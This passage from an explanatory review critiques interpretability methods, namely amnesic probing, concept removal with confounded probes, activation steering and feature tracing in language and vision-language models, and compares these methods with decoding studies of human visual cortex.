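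They also reported that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance for word prediction (0.085, *p* = .87). This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because with six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and raw accuracy is misleading when one label is as common as it is for names. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beat always guessing the most common label gives a correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word prediction. The phrase boundaries are a better argument against inferring use from accuracy.

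Even that result depended on the task. When BERT predicted a hidden word, its accuracy was about 57%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by about one point more than random removal did. Removing broad part of speech in this setting lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. After this removal, BERT often predicted nouns and verbs where a conjunction or determiner belonged, as would be expected if it no longer had part-of-speech information.

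The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so an edit with no effect doesn't prove that the network ignores the property. Later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. When the researchers removed broad part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

Control tasks are not a good baseline for experiments that remove a probe's directions. A probe learns a control task's random labels by recognising words, so removing the probe's directions removes word identity, which BERT needs to predict words. The resulting drop in accuracy would therefore be of little help in judging whether the drop from removing part of speech was genuine.

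### Removal guided by a confounded probe

The random control shows that the removed directions matter to the network, but not that they carry only the intended property. Elazar and colleagues tried to check this by attaching the correct label to each edited activation and retraining the output layer. Accuracy recovered for every property except dependency type. They acknowledge that the removal may still have taken out unrelated information that the retrained layer could compensate for.

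Kumar, Tan and Sharma make this objection in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They prove that a probe can give weight to a correlated property even when the target feature alone would be enough for perfect accuracy.

Suppose a network stores two numbers for each person, *p* for profession and *g* for gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of *p* alone. The training data for a gender probe contain people at (1, 2), (−1, 2), (1, −2) and (−1, −2), plus two harder cases at (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The sign of *g* gives everyone's gender, so the probe doesn't need *p*. But common training methods maximize the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. A probe that uses only *g* has a margin of 0.8, while one that uses 0.6*p* + 0.8*g* has a margin of 1, so training gives profession some weight.

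Removing the probe's direction replaces *p* with 0.64*p* − 0.48*g*. The person at (1, 2) now has a value of −0.32 and the person at (1, −2) has 1.6, so the classifier classifies them differently even though they have the same profession. Among the four people who are not hard cases, its output now depends entirely on gender, and its accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%. Under amnesic probing, this drop would count as evidence that the classifier had been using gender. The usual control, removing a random direction, wouldn't expose the mistake, because in a layer with hundreds of dimensions it would hardly affect *p*.

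Repeating the removal can erase features other than the intended one. If gender and profession are correlated, a probe can still predict gender from profession after gender itself is removed, so the next round removes profession too.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma found the same problem in trained networks. They trained classifiers on data in which an unwanted property never varied, so the classifiers could not rely on it, and then removed that property. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted property was the presence of negation words. Its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's data. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping the removal early did not reliably help. In an artificial task where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, by the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, it was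 more sensitive to the unwanted property than before the removal.

Newer methods for removing a feature disturb the rest of the representation less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested two of them. Mean projection removes the direction between the classes' average activations, and LEACE erases linear information while changing the activations as little as possible. Both passed control tests that the original method failed. But class averages also differ in any property that correlates with the label, so these methods can still remove a confound.

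*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes scoring an edit by its completeness (how fully it changes the target property) and its selectivity (how little it changes other properties). Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" in a different sense. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit that does nothing scores zero even though it is perfectly selective. This is a sensible check, but selectivity can account only for the other properties that researchers have thought to measure.

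### When the network uses the confound

An intervention can also mislead when it works as intended. Suppose the light sensor that registers only brightness controls a display that shows "dog" for high readings and "cat" for low ones. A probe trained to predict species from photographs in which most dogs are outdoors will rely on the brightness reading. Raising that reading changes "cat" to "dog" every time, while equal changes elsewhere in the device have no effect.

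The experiment shows that the output depends on what the probe found, but not that the device uses species. Testing that requires changing the input, for example by photographing the same cat in bright light. Interventions on the decoded feature therefore complement tests with planted confounds but cannot replace them.

### Accurate probes that steer poorly

The best direction for predicting a feature is often not the best one for changing it. Suppose one unit carries a feature plus some noise, and another carries only the same noise. The most accurate probe subtracts the second unit from the first, because this cancels the noise. Half of the probe's weight is on a unit that doesn't vary with the feature, so steering along the probe's direction changes that unit too. The difference between the two classes' average activations is zero on that unit, so steering along this difference leaves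 it unchanged.

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a linear probe perfectly separated Llama 3.1 70B's activations at headings that introduced code from those at headings that introduced reasoning. The paper then used several directions of equal length to discourage the model from using tools. Average tool use was 1.24 with the probe's direction, 0.24 with the difference between the two groups' average activations, 1.68 with a random direction, and 1.76 with the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The probe's direction had some effect, but testing only that direction would have greatly underestimated how easily the model's behaviour could be changed.

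*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a similar gap for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations tested across layers, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between averages than the best probing direction was. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly influence later processing. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and steering improved substantially. Weak steering along an ordinary probe's direction is therefore poor evidence that a network does not use the feature.

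Random controls also need care, because steering along a random direction can itself change a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering an OLMo language model along a random direction lowered its rate of story events labelled "social" by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The probe's direction had much larger effects, raising the rate by 24 to 34 points compared with the random direction, or lowering it by 18 to 25 when reversed. But the paper used only one random direction, and others might have had larger or smaller effects.

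### Separate probes, overlapping effects

*From Isolation to Entanglement* tested whether concepts can be changed separately if their probes don't confuse them with one another. It used Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, with artificial sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. A probe for the past tense, for example, detected tense almost perfectly and was at chance on the other three concepts.

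The steering used features from sparse autoencoders instead of the probes' directions. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense" or "science", the researchers chose the feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They then steered with that feature and divided the change in the intended value by the total change in all values of the other concepts. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and autoencoders, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect.

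However, the total covers seven to nine other values, so even a ratio of 0.25 means that the target changed about twice as much as the average unrelated value. The researchers measured these changes with probes on the final layer, which gives only indirect evidence of the text the model would write.

Steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The features did not interact, but each one still affected several concepts. A researcher who changes the output by steering "sentiment" therefore cannot assume that sentiment alone caused the change. The experiment did not include steering along the probes' own directions, so it does not show how selective that would have been.

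### Objects and directions in driving scenes

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) checked their probes for both artefacts and causal effects. They studied six small models that answer questions about images. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one concept, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which of a truck's indicators was on. They trained the probes on images from some simulated towns and tested them on images from another.

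Matched images remove confounds such as weather and background, but a probe might still rely on a quirk of the simulator. To check this, Theodoridis and colleagues tested the pedestrian probes on real street photographs. The probes were 82% to 98% accurate at detecting whether a pedestrian was present and 62% to 90% accurate at detecting how many there were. Pedestrian and traffic barrel probes also had more similar weights when both detected presence, or both detected number, than when they detected different concepts. In one model, though, the weights of the two presence probes had little in common.

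They then steered the models along the probes' directions while the models described an image. For example, steering one model from "one person" to "two people" changed its description from a man crossing the road to a man and a woman. Steering removed pedestrians from at least 94% of the descriptions that had mentioned them. In a model specialised for driving, the number of pedestrians was easy to decode, but steering changed it in only 3 of 38 descriptions. That model often gave generic answers about the car moving forward, which may explain some of the failures.

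These success rates are hard to interpret because the study reports no random-direction baseline. Each image also got five attempts at different steering strengths, and one success was enough to count. For left and right, a random disturbance might produce the "correct" change fairly often. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of switching the answer, at least one of five would succeed 67% of the time. A change from one person to a man and a woman is harder to explain this way.

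The models also failed to use information that was available to them. One answered the question about the truck's indicators at chance (50%), although a probe on its final layer was 99.9% accurate. But steering along a probe's direction changed the indicator in 26 of 31 descriptions it wrote. So a direction can influence what a model writes when researchers steer along it, even if the model makes poor use of it when answering a question.

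### Tracing the source of a probe's score

Steering shows what happens after a probe's direction changes. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead traced which earlier computations produce the probe's score. They approximated parts of the network with sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and followed each feature's contribution to the score. They also traced the features that contributed to the model's next token.

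In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity probe lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time and left the probe's average score at 101.8. Palit and colleagues conclude that recognising a concept and producing output rely on separate mechanisms.

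The procedure partly produces this separation, because it selects features that matter for one result and not the other. Many features contributed to both, and removing those lowered the toxicity score even further, to 36.5, and changed the next token in 38% of cases. For truthfulness, removing the probe-only features changed the next token in 25% of cases in Gemma and had almost no effect on the probe's score in Llama 3.2 1B. Checking only the next token can also miss ways the model uses a feature, since detecting an insult might affect only the output several words later.

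Tracing is perhaps more useful for finding confounds. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe appeared in 87 of 100 cases and responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews. Palit and colleagues think it detects the kind of text rather than the opinion. A feature equally active in both classes cannot separate them, but it can raise every score, so a high score on another kind of text need not mean that the text is positive. One important feature for the truthfulness probe responded to place names, which suggests that the probe partly depended on the topics of its training statements.

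### Why V1 is harder to test

Researchers can rarely do anything comparable in human V1. An fMRI scanner only records activity. Magnetic pulses sent through the skull can disturb visual cortex, but they affect a region far larger than a voxel. Electrodes implanted for medical reasons are more precise, but they reach only a small part of V1, and few people have them.

Even a device that could set the activity of every voxel would not reproduce the edits researchers make to networks. A decoder's weights identify which voxels to make more active, but not which neurons within them. Driving all the neurons in a voxel equally would excite cells with every orientation preference, so it might not add any orientation signal that later areas could use.

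Brain decoding alone cannot show that the rest of the brain uses the pattern the decoder relies on. A correlation between the decoder's performance and the person's does not show this either, because a third factor, such as attention, may both make the pattern clearer and improve the person's answers.
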